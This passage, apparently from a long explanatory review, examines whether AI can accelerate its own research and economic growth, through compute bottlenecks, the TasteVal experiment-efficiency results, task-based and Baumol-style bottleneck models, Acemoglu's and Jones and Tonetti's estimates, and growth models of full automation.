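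To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates. Both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of the draws. Only the capability return did in 37 percent, only the efficiency return did in 7 percent, and neither did in 7 percent.

The 49 percent is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose, and other reasonable choices would give a different share. Tadepalli says explicitly that it is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. For efficiency growth, Tadepalli gave half the weight to an estimate from falling prices and a sixth to each of three others. Using only the price estimate would give a central efficiency return of 1.36, while using only the estimate that excludes gains from scale would give 0.10. The data also come from past AI development, when humans did most of the research. The model omits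 some factors, such as the computation that researchers need for experiments, and more draws would not correct for this.

Counting this computation as a research input could reverse the central result. Tadepalli cites a calculation in which research inputs then grow by 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. With that faster growth, the efficiency return would be 0.80, and the loop would slow down.

### Do AI researchers run out of chips for experiments?

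Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If better AI supplies more and more thinking but the number of chips stays constant, experiments may become the bottleneck.

Whether AI can overcome diminishing returns in AI research depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computation. If it is above one, researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments with more thought. If it is below one, limited computation caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Acceleration could then sustain itself only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced, so that even a constant number of human researchers could set it off. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this condition fairly implausible.

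They tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of four developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace staff with computation should do so when computation gets cheaper relative to wages. This gives the equation

log(research computation per employee) = σ × log(wage / price of computation) + constant

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. The estimate was 2.58, which means that computation and researchers replace each other easily.

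Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of computation with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its best models, because realistic tests of new ideas get larger as those models do. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments became −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make researchers and large experiments perfect complements, so adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

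The estimates differ because the price of a calculation fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computation. With the price measured per calculation, this suggests that they were replacing researchers with computation as it got cheaper. With the price measured per experiment, it suggests that they kept buying computation as it got more expensive because they could not do without it.

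The data are not enough to settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and the staff figures do not separate researchers from other employees. Most seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computation. They assumed it was always a third of training computation, which makes the number of full-sized experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training.

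People who doubt the bottleneck reply that researchers can use experiments more efficiently by choosing more promising ideas, designing tests more carefully, or trying ideas on small models and extrapolating. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed efficiency gain raises the ceiling once without removing the bottleneck. Acceleration would continue only if AI kept getting better at learning from small experiments.

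### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how efficiently AI uses experiments. They wrote eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data and training a language model. The model under evaluation proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

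Claude Opus 5.5 used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed 23 hours of chip time to reach a certain score, Opus 5.5 would typically need ten. Its attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Among the leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

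The growth in this saving is good evidence for the reply to Whitfill and Wu. Choosing better experiments has a similar effect to using faster chips, and the saving doubles every three months, far faster than chip sales are growing. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better research judgement alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the trend will continue and carry over to the most advanced AI research.

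There are reasons to doubt that it will carry over fully. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. Experiments on a single chip also avoid the hardest part of the bottleneck, which is finding out whether a small-scale result holds in a training run on many thousands of chips. Finally, the measure is of time on the same hardware, and a model that needs half as many successive experiments does not necessarily need half as many chips.

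The models' final scores, measured against the experts' results without accounting for the computation used, doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. So although the models became much quicker at reaching the experts' level, their final results kept improving at the same pace.

TasteVal gives the model its research problem, so it does not test whether AI can choose a problem worth solving. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark addresses this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 performed best, agreeing with the researchers 60 percent of the time at its highest effort. Guessing would give 50 percent, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree 77 percent of the time. AI was still clearly behind humans on this benchmark, although it measures agreement with researchers'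 opinions, not whether the preferred projects succeed.

### When some research tasks stay slow

Some research tasks, such as experiments, may stay slow while others speed up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones calculated how much such tasks limit what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called the "marginal returns to intelligence".

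In his model, machines do some research tasks and people do the rest. Machines take a third of research spending, about the share of everything other than labour in official statistics, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. Suppose that machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Progress then speeds up by a factor of only

1 / (1 − 1/3)² = 2.25

Moving the money once spent on machines to the remaining tasks accounts for a factor of 1.5 in this gain. Another factor of 1.5 comes from using the unlimited machine output to partly make up for scarce human work. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and microscopes, buildings and materials account for the rest, the total gain is a factor of 1.44.

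Progress can speed up much more if AI also takes over human tasks. The next table keeps the assumption of infinitely good machines.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum increase in the speed of research |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25× |
| 25% | 4× |
| 50% | 9× |
| 90% | 225× |

To make research ten times as fast, AI has to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however intelligent it is. Beyond that point, giving AI a wider range of tasks helps more than making it more intelligent.

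Benjamin Jones bases his estimate of the bottleneck's strength partly on a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields that found a median elasticity of about one half. That study looked at how people in a team complement each other, so it may not apply to machines. Jones adds that his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much.

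He expects the limits to be weakest in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI solved many mathematical problems in 2026, which fits this expectation. AI research is in between, since much of it is software design but the experiments are expensive. If experiments take two-thirds of a developer's research budget and AI becomes infinitely good at everything else, the same formula again gives a factor of 2.25. That would be a large one-time gain, but progress would not keep accelerating unless AI also made the experiments more productive.

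Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within software. If two processes each use half of the computation for training, and AI improves only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall. They call this a growth spurt and expect it where AI can easily check its improvements, as it can when making code run faster but not when designing a new kind of network.

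### Picking the low apples

Most models of the loop assume that AI either makes human researchers faster or replaces them entirely. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, propose something in between. Possible improvements are like apples on a tree. An agent picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while humans pick slowly and can reach every apple. The share of apples left on the tree is

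h × e^(−a×X − b×L) + (1 − h) × e^(−b×L)

where h is the share within the agent's reach, X and L are spending on agents and humans, and a and b are the speeds at which they pick. The table assumes that agents can reach 60 percent of the apples and pick ten times as fast per dollar.

| Spending | Apples left, agents only | Apples left, humans only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 61% |
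| 1 | 40% | 37% |
| 2 | 40% | 14% |

Agents make much faster progress than human researchers at first, but once they have found the easy improvements, further spending on them achieves nothing. Even if one agent can do a week of a researcher's work, two agents won't necessarily do two weeks' worth. The best plan is to use agents first and then return to human researchers. Each new generation of models causes a jump in progress but does not permanently raise the growth rate.

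Evidence from early 2026 fits this description. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work for about two days on improving how a small language model is trained. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together cut the training time by about 11 percent. Karpathy called the improvements real but not groundbreaking. In a public competition to train a GPT-2-sized model as quickly as possible, two contributions from AI saved around 1 percent each, while Muon, a new training method from human researchers, had saved 21 percent.

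The TasteVal results are similar, with models reaching the experts' level quickly but improving their final results more slowly. However, models can now solve much harder problems than when Cunningham and Shetty wrote. They quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who had described AI as solving the easiest problems, but OpenAI's agents have since solved many important ones.

The most important factor is therefore how quickly each generation of AI improves the capabilities of the next. Cunningham and Shetty measure this by an agent's time horizon. The loop sustains itself if each doubling of an agent's horizon lets it find enough improvements to more than double its successor's horizon. That depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain undiscovered, which nobody knows in advance. Cunningham and Shetty's basic model also leaves out human discoveries that allow agents to find new improvements,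 such as a new training method whose settings agents can tune.

### Why reported speedups mislead

AI developers now report large gains in their own research, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while respondents to Anthropic's survey reported a fourfold gain. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company also compared Claude's decisions about how to continue a research project with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for 2025 models.

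These figures all show increases that would be hard to explain without a real and growing contribution from AI, but the size of the increases is much harder to interpret. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher's work as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, since an agent may write more of them to solve the same problem, or write programs that nobody would previously have thought worth the effort.

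Workers who report their own speedup have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI, and they may think of the tasks where it helped most. METR avoided this problem in early 2025 by randomly deciding whether experienced software developers could use AI on each task, and found that AI made them less productive. Today's models are far better, so the result is weak evidence of their effect, but it shows how uncertain the starting point for any long-run comparison is. In a larger follow-up later that year, developers were selective about which tasks they submitted, and their reports of the time they spent were unreliable.

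The loop condition depends on the additional benefit of a slightly better model. Even an accurate speedup estimate would not measure this, because it compares having AI with having none. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of the additional benefit. A developer could give some research teams its newest model, leave others with the previous one, and compare how much progress they make with the same number of chips.

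## Why might ever-cheaper computation add little to economic growth?

Even if AI research speeds up and computation becomes almost free, incomes might rise only modestly, because people also want housing, meals and nursing care, which cheap computation doesn't necessarily make easier to supply. How much richer people become depends on how much they initially spent on computation and on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computation can replace other things.

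Take an economy in which people spend 20 percent of their income on tasks that computers do and 80 percent on everything else. Let p be the price of computation as a fraction of its starting level, and σ again the elasticity of substitution. If σ stays constant, real income grows by the factor

1 / (0.2 × p^(1−σ) + 0.8)^(1/(1−σ))

or p^(−0.2) in the special case where σ is exactly one.

| Price of computation | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 |
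|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| 1/10 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 1.58 | 1.78 |
| 1/100 | 1.25 | 1.49 | 2.51 | 4.21 |
| 1/10,000 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 6.31 | 61 |
| Free | 1.25 | 1.56 | no limit | no limit |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between computation and other things, is zero, people use the two in fixed proportions. Once computation is free, they can spend all their income on the other things, which used to take 80 percent of it, so they can buy 25 percent more of everything, and the gains end there. When σ is 0.5, they can also substitute extra computation for some of the other things, which raises real income by another 25 percent. Real income then stops at 1.56 times its old level, however much chips improve. The gains continue without limit only if σ is one or more.

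Halving the price of computation raises income by 11 to 16 percent in every column, so it would be hard to tell from early data which column describes the economy. The gains differ enormously once the price has fallen to a ten-thousandth of its starting level, which would take about 33 years if computation per dollar improved by 32 percent a year, the long-run rate for AI chips.

### Hulten's rule and Baumol's cost disease

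In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten published a rule for adding up productivity gains across sectors. In a competitive economy, a small gain in one sector raises total productivity by that gain multiplied by the sector's sales as a share of GDP. If a sector whose sales equal 2 percent of GDP becomes 10 percent more productive, the whole economy becomes 0.2 percent more productive.

The rule works for small changes. Over longer periods the share changes too, and the economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why spending often shifts away from the activities that improve fastest. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did in Beethoven's time, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would find other work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts, a growing share of spending goes to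 the activity that isn't improving. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

The opposite can happen if substitution is easy. People then shift their spending towards the fast-improving sector, and the whole economy's growth rate gradually rises to match that sector's. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) calls this "cost euphoria". The next table starts again with a 20 percent share for computation. Productivity grows by 30 percent a year in computation and 1 percent elsewhere, continuously compounded.

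| Year | Share of computation, σ = 0.5 | Growth of the economy | Share of computation, σ = 1.25 | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 6.8% | 20% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 2.6% | 34% | 10.9% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 52% | 16.0% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 69% | 20.9% |

Technology improves at the same speed in both halves of the table. In the first half, computation becomes so cheap that it makes up only a tiny share of spending, and further improvement therefore adds little to economic growth.

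### Acemoglu's estimate from 2024

The best-known low forecast for AI is an application of Hulten's rule. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied three numbers. About 20 percent of work, weighted by its economic importance, consisted of tasks exposed to AI. Companies would find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of those tasks within ten years. The average cost saving on each would be about 14 percent. The result is

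0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over a whole decade. Acemoglu then lowered this to 0.53 percent, because the evidence on savings came from tasks that were easy for AI and later ones would be harder. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of these choices in the same year and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

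AI progress has made most of the inputs outdated. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, from a time when companies often had to pay for custom systems. Companies can now rent general-purpose models, and the price of a given capability has fallen five- to tenfold a year. The savings estimate came from experiments in which early chatbots helped people with writing and customer support. An agent that finishes a coding task for the price of a minute of a developer's time saves far more than 14 percent, at least when the result needs little checking. The list of exposed tasks also predates such agents.

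Acemoglu's method does not itself imply a small effect. If 40 percent of work were exposed, three-quarters of that were profitable to automate and the savings were 50 percent (numbers chosen only for illustration), the same multiplication would give 15 percent over ten years. His doubts about complicated tasks that depend on context have held up better than his numbers. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) gives those doubts as a main reason for his low figure.

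### What spending on computers implies about substitution

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily companies replace labour with capital. Those studies mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates are upper bounds for σ because they also include the effect of companies moving tasks from workers to machines.

Their other evidence is the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If the elasticity were above one, falling prices should have raised the share.

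This supports an elasticity below one, but not as low as 0.3. According to estimates by Nordhaus and by Coyle and Hampton, the price of a calculation on ordinary processors fell roughly 200-fold between 2000 and 2022. If σ were 0.3 and nothing else had changed, that fall would have cut the income share from 4.3 to about 0.1 percent. A drop to 3.0 percent fits a σ of about 0.93. The comparison is crude because the income share covers more than processors, but the gap between 0.1 and 3.0 percent is very large.

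In Jones and Tonetti's theory, better computers lower the share of income that computers earn, while new uses for computers raise it. Between 1945 and 2000 the new uses had the larger effect, as computing equipment's share of the American capital stock rose 23-fold. Since 2000 the two effects have nearly cancelled out. A forecast therefore depends at least as much on how quickly AI takes over new tasks as on σ. With a fixed set of tasks and a σ of 0.9, the limit in the first example would be 9.3 times the original income instead of 1.56.

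### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus wanted to check whether an economic singularity, a sharp and lasting acceleration of growth, was approaching. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, his main simulation holds labour constant, makes capital 10 percent more productive every year, and sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital at 1.25. Capital slowly comes to dominate the economy and growth accelerates, even though the pace of innovation never changes. Nordhaus looked in American data for six signs that an economy on this path should show.

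| Sign of an approaching singularity | Did Nordhaus find it? |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent | Yes, but slowly |
| Capital goods become very cheap | No, outside computing their prices fell slowly |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes, but slowly |
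| Wage growth speeds up | No |

*Are we approaching the singularity?* reports that four of the six signs of a singularity were missing, and that the other two were developing too slowly for one to arrive before 2100.

Some of the signs have since changed. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, though Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that the pickup mostly began before generative AI. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of income at 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023. At that pace, it would take about another 150 years to reach 100 percent. Information capital must have grown in importance since then, with five technology companies alone investing 2.3 percent of GDP in 2026. The jump in memory prices moved the third sign in the wrong direction, at least for a while.

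These tests are good at detecting an acceleration that has already started. They are less useful for forecasting one, because Nordhaus's data come from decades in which computers could do only a narrow range of tasks. Nordhaus thought the range of tasks was crucial. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can, but that productivity would not rise much faster than before. Nordhaus replied that if computers could do all that, productivity probably would rise much faster.

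### Free software and free office work

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold back total output "weak links". People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. America's long-run growth rate stayed near 2 percent a year through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Perhaps each of these inventions only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same.

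Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines suddenly became infinitely good at some tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. They also assume that cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of GDP. If AI did all of this work for free, GDP would rise by only about 19 percent.

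The calculation behind that last figure holds the output of all other tasks constant, as if the displaced office workers did no other work. The worked example at the start of this section assumed instead that people shift their spending, and therefore labour and capital, to whatever is still scarce. With σ at 0.3, the two assumptions give very different results.

| Share of the economy that becomes free | Gain if displaced workers and capital stay idle | Gain if they move to the remaining tasks |
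|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 19% | 78% |
| 95% | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |

In the first few years, the gain would probably be closer to the middle column, because an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician. Over decades it should move towards the last column, though not all the way, since some people would be less productive in their new jobs. The gain is finite either way, but 78 percent is still large, equal to about 29 years of growth at 2 percent.

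Software's 2 percent share of spending can also be a misleading guide to AI. It measures what people now spend on programs, whereas AI may take over tasks that companies now pay people to do, such as bookkeeping or legal research. Using the same share for AI assumes that AI will not spread much further.

### Two growth paths

For a longer forecast, Jones and Tonetti build a model in which automation spreads gradually and workers do move. Either people or machines can do each task, and a company switches to machines once they are cheaper. Research consists of the same kinds of tasks, so automation produces more ideas, which improve machines and so lead to more automation.

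The model's numbers come from American history since 1950. By these estimates, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Switching a task to a machine brings no gain at first, because the machine and the worker cost the same at that point. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did.

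The simulations run forward from there.

| Scenario | How much faster machines improve than people | Projected growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI continues past automation | 3.6 points a year | 2.5 percent a year by 2075; incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend |
| The whole economy improves like the computer industry | 9.5 points a year | Over 6 percent by 2030 and nearly 10 percent by 2040 |

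In the second scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Weak links delay the acceleration in this case but don't prevent it. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones gave a newer version of this scenario in which growth reaches 13 percent in 2040. He summed up the results as showing that growth could explode, "but slowly".

Jones and Tonetti ran the first scenario three times, assuming that machines eventually do every task, that they approach this point without ever reaching it, or that people always do 3 percent of tasks. The long-run outcomes range from explosive growth to near-stagnation, but the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. Nordhaus's tests could not distinguish them either.

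The model's least reliable input is the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones were automated in which year. According to its answers, automation in private business rose from 33 percent of tasks in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, the advantage of machines could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The exact numbers deserve little weight, since that draft projected incomes 19 percent above trend in 2060 and the March version projected 13 percent.

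### Is AI ordinary capital?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that nothing in this model is specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. Coey suggests adding "digital workers", a third input besides machines and people, which companies could accumulate separately by spending on AI.

Counting AI as workers instead of capital would not by itself change the result. The model already allows capital to replace a worker completely at any task, and a digital worker that cannot wire a building leaves wiring as much of a bottleneck as before. Coey's suggestion matters because the supply of digital workers could grow faster than capital does in the model. People in the model invest a fixed 20 percent of GDP in capital of all kinds, whereas the total computing power of AI chips has been growing 2.6-fold a year. Even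 the computer-industry scenario may therefore be too slow for the tasks that AI can do, though it could still be too fast for the others.

Coey also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at all tasks together. In reality, as nursing or construction takes up more of people's spending, inventors have more reason to work on it. This is a serious gap, and filling it would make projected growth faster than Jones and Tonetti's estimate. How much faster is unclear, because a large reward for a robot nurse doesn't show that anyone can build one soon. Coey adds that AI might change the research process itself, for instance by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. The model keeps the exponents of its idea production function at values based on the past: λ = 1 for research effort and ϕ = −2 for the existing stock of ideas (ϕ stands for 1 − β in the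 earlier equation). Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) offers a more direct challenge, predicting at least 30 percent growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects robots to do general labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outdo people at any of these tasks that growth requires, and also notes that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

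How long physical work remains a bottleneck after machines take over office work could depend on how fast computation grows. In an example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, which is a rough guess. With computation growing by about 22 percent a year, machines take over cognitive tasks after 11.5 years and physical ones after 92. If computation grew 2.5-fold a year instead, as sales of AI chips recently have, the gap would shrink from 80 years to about 18. But chip sales cannot grow that fast for so long without a much larger economy, and robots also need motors, hands and factories.

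*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that economists' and AI experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how quickly AI would improve.

### What the 2026 statistics show

Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen roughly a thousandfold, a result reproduced in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*. But Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, found that AI has had small effects on overall productivity growth and small, mixed effects on jobs. They found some evidence that it has affected people early in their careers and a few narrow occupations. Adoption is spreading quickly, but most firms don't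 use AI intensively or don't use it at all.

Hulten's rule suggests that a large effect would have been surprising. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $118 billion a year, roughly 0.1 percent of the world's output. If the amount customers get for each dollar grows five- to tenfold every year, the gain is worth about 0.15 to 0.2 percent of output a year. That is too small to detect amid the economy's normal fluctuations, and it is probably an overestimate because customers keep moving to newer models that cost more to run.

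The effect may not stay small. By the same arithmetic, if AI revenue tripled annually for two more years while prices kept falling at the same rate, AI would add more than one percentage point a year to growth. For now, AI's share of spending is rising as its price falls, as in the "cost euphoria" case. The share can't rise indefinitely, but a bottleneck in Baumol's sense would make it fall, and there is no sign of that so far.

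The small effects so far could also reflect a delay. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that earlier technological revolutions took years or decades to appear in economic data, because businesses had to adapt first. Electric motors are the standard example. Factory owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a central steam engine, and American industry did not finish the change until the 1940s, according to Senate testimony by Rinehart (2026) that draws on the historian Paul David.

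Bottlenecks and delays are hard to tell apart because a bottleneck inside a company often causes the delay. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Charles Jones points out that radiologists are now more numerous and better paid, because they do more than read scans. An economist could call the rest of their job either a permanent weak link or a task that AI has not reached yet, and employment figures would look the same in either case.

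Better evidence would come from companies that adopted AI early and use it heavily. If delay is the main cause, their total output per worker should keep pulling ahead of their competitors' as they reorganise, whereas if bottlenecks are, they should show large gains in a few tasks and a one-time gain overall. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the total effect is likely to stay modest for a long time in either case, because reorganisation takes decades. Charles Jones expects growth to accelerate only slowly, but believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

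### What GDP misses

GDP values goods and services at the prices people pay, so it can miss much of the benefit of something that becomes nearly free. If someone drafts a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, measured spending falls by $500, even though the person still gets a will and keeps the money. Statisticians try to correct for lower prices and better quality, but they need a comparable product from the year before, and there often isn't one for a new AI service.

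Health could be a larger omission from GDP. Conversable Economist highlights Charles Jones's point that AI might speed up research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, and give people alive today decades more of healthy life. GDP would include the drug sales and the extra years of work, but not the value of the added years to the people who live them.

Jones argues that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers. AI has to improve nearly every link in the chain to make an economy much richer, but a criminal who uses it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory needs to damage only one.

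## Under what assumptions do standard growth models predict accelerating growth?

Standard growth theory sets no upper limit on the growth rate. In Solow's model, growth slows because people can add machines but not workers, so each new machine has less labour to work with. If machines could do everything workers do, growth would instead depend on how quickly machines can produce more machines. Most of the disagreement is about how complete the automation has to be and how soon it could happen.

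### When machines can do all the work

The Cobb-Douglas firm described earlier raised its output by only 23 percent when it doubled its capital, because its workforce stayed the same. If the firm could buy machines that fully replace workers, it could double both its equipment and its workforce through investment alone, and its output would double too. The law of diminishing returns would still hold, since a factory that adds robots without adding tools gets less from each robot. But the law applies only when some input is fixed, and here the firm can increase every input by investing.

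Output is then proportional to capital:

Y = a × K

growth rate of capital = s × a − δ

Here a is yearly output per unit of capital, s is the share of income that people save, and δ is the share of capital that wears out. Economists call this the AK model. Trammell and Korinek describe a as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

If people save 20 percent of income, 5 percent of capital wears out each year and a is 0.5, the economy grows by 5 percent a year forever, even without technological progress. This growth is exponential, but it accelerates only if a rises. The table compares a constant a with one that rises by 2 percent a year.

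| Year | Output per unit of capital (rising) | Growth of output | Level of output | Level if the ratio stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 7.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 11.8% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 1.10 | 19.1% | 133 | 7.4 |
| 60 | 1.64 | 29.8% | 16,400 | 20 |

This is a double exponential, the shape Kurzweil fitted to computing. Output becomes enormous but never infinite.

The predicted growth rate depends heavily on the starting value of *a*. American output is a little over a third of the value of the country's capital stock. With *a* at one third, the formula gives growth of 1.7 percent a year, no faster than today. Full automation therefore brings a boom only if the new machines produce far more per dollar than existing capital does.

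Land and minerals stay fixed even if the supply of labour can grow. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at less than 5 percent. If everything that people can build has a combined exponent of 0.95, long-run growth is the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05. Technology that improves by 1 percent a year then produces growth of 20 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent when capital's exponent is one third. But with the same saving and depreciation rates as above, and output starting at a third of the capital stock, growth would take about a century to reach even 10 percent.

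### How much automation is enough?

Aghion and colleagues modelled an economy in which machines take over tasks one after another. Suppose that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half and that machines can do a share b of them. Once capital is plentiful, the remaining human tasks limit output:

maximum output = L / (1 − b)²

Halving the share of tasks that need people raises this limit fourfold, because the same workers concentrate on half as many tasks. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, the economy grows by about 2 percent a year. After 300 years, people do only 5 percent of the tasks they do now and growth is still 2 percent, so nearly complete automation is compatible with ordinary growth. If machines took over 5 percent of the remaining tasks a year, growth would be about 10 percent, as long as people saved enough to supply the machines.

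The limit disappears only when machines can do every task, or when automation permanently outpaces the supply of capital. Trammell and Korinek add that this could happen even if robots never improved. As long as a machine that can do all work can be built at some price, rising wages eventually make it worth buying. A machine with every human ability could also do any new tasks people invent for themselves.

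Automating research has a weaker effect if production still needs people. Growth then accelerates only if the return to research, r, is above one, the same condition as for AI research on a fixed number of chips. Bloom and colleagues estimate that r is about one third for the whole economy. At that value, with a growing population, automating research raises long-run growth per person from one third of the population growth rate to one half, which is too small an increase to call explosive.

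Growth could still be fast for a time along the way. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips of early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months.

Their review places the main cases as follows.

| What machines can do | Conditions | Long-run growth |
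|---|---|---|
| All production | Technology constant | Exponential |
| All production | Technology improves steadily | The growth rate itself rises exponentially |
| All production | Technology improves steadily, some land or minerals essential | Exponential, much faster than now |
| All research | r below one | Somewhat faster, if the population grows |
| All research | r above one | Hyperbolic |
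| All production and research | Ideas get harder to find | Hyperbolic, unless resources become a severe bottleneck |

Other theories of innovation predict less dramatic growth. An inventor earns profits only until a competitor invents something better, so very rapid progress makes each invention less profitable to fund. In an appendix to their paper, Aghion, Jones and Jones show that this effect could cause AI to slow growth or even end it, if some steps in research still need people. Research may also require experiments that must be done in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard models assume each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. The article calls this implausible, though its author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

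### A workforce that companies can build

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the case for acceleration in numbers. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30 percent, which excludes recoveries from a crash. Their main argument gives a simple condition for hyperbolic growth:

exponent on inputs people can build + return to research > 1

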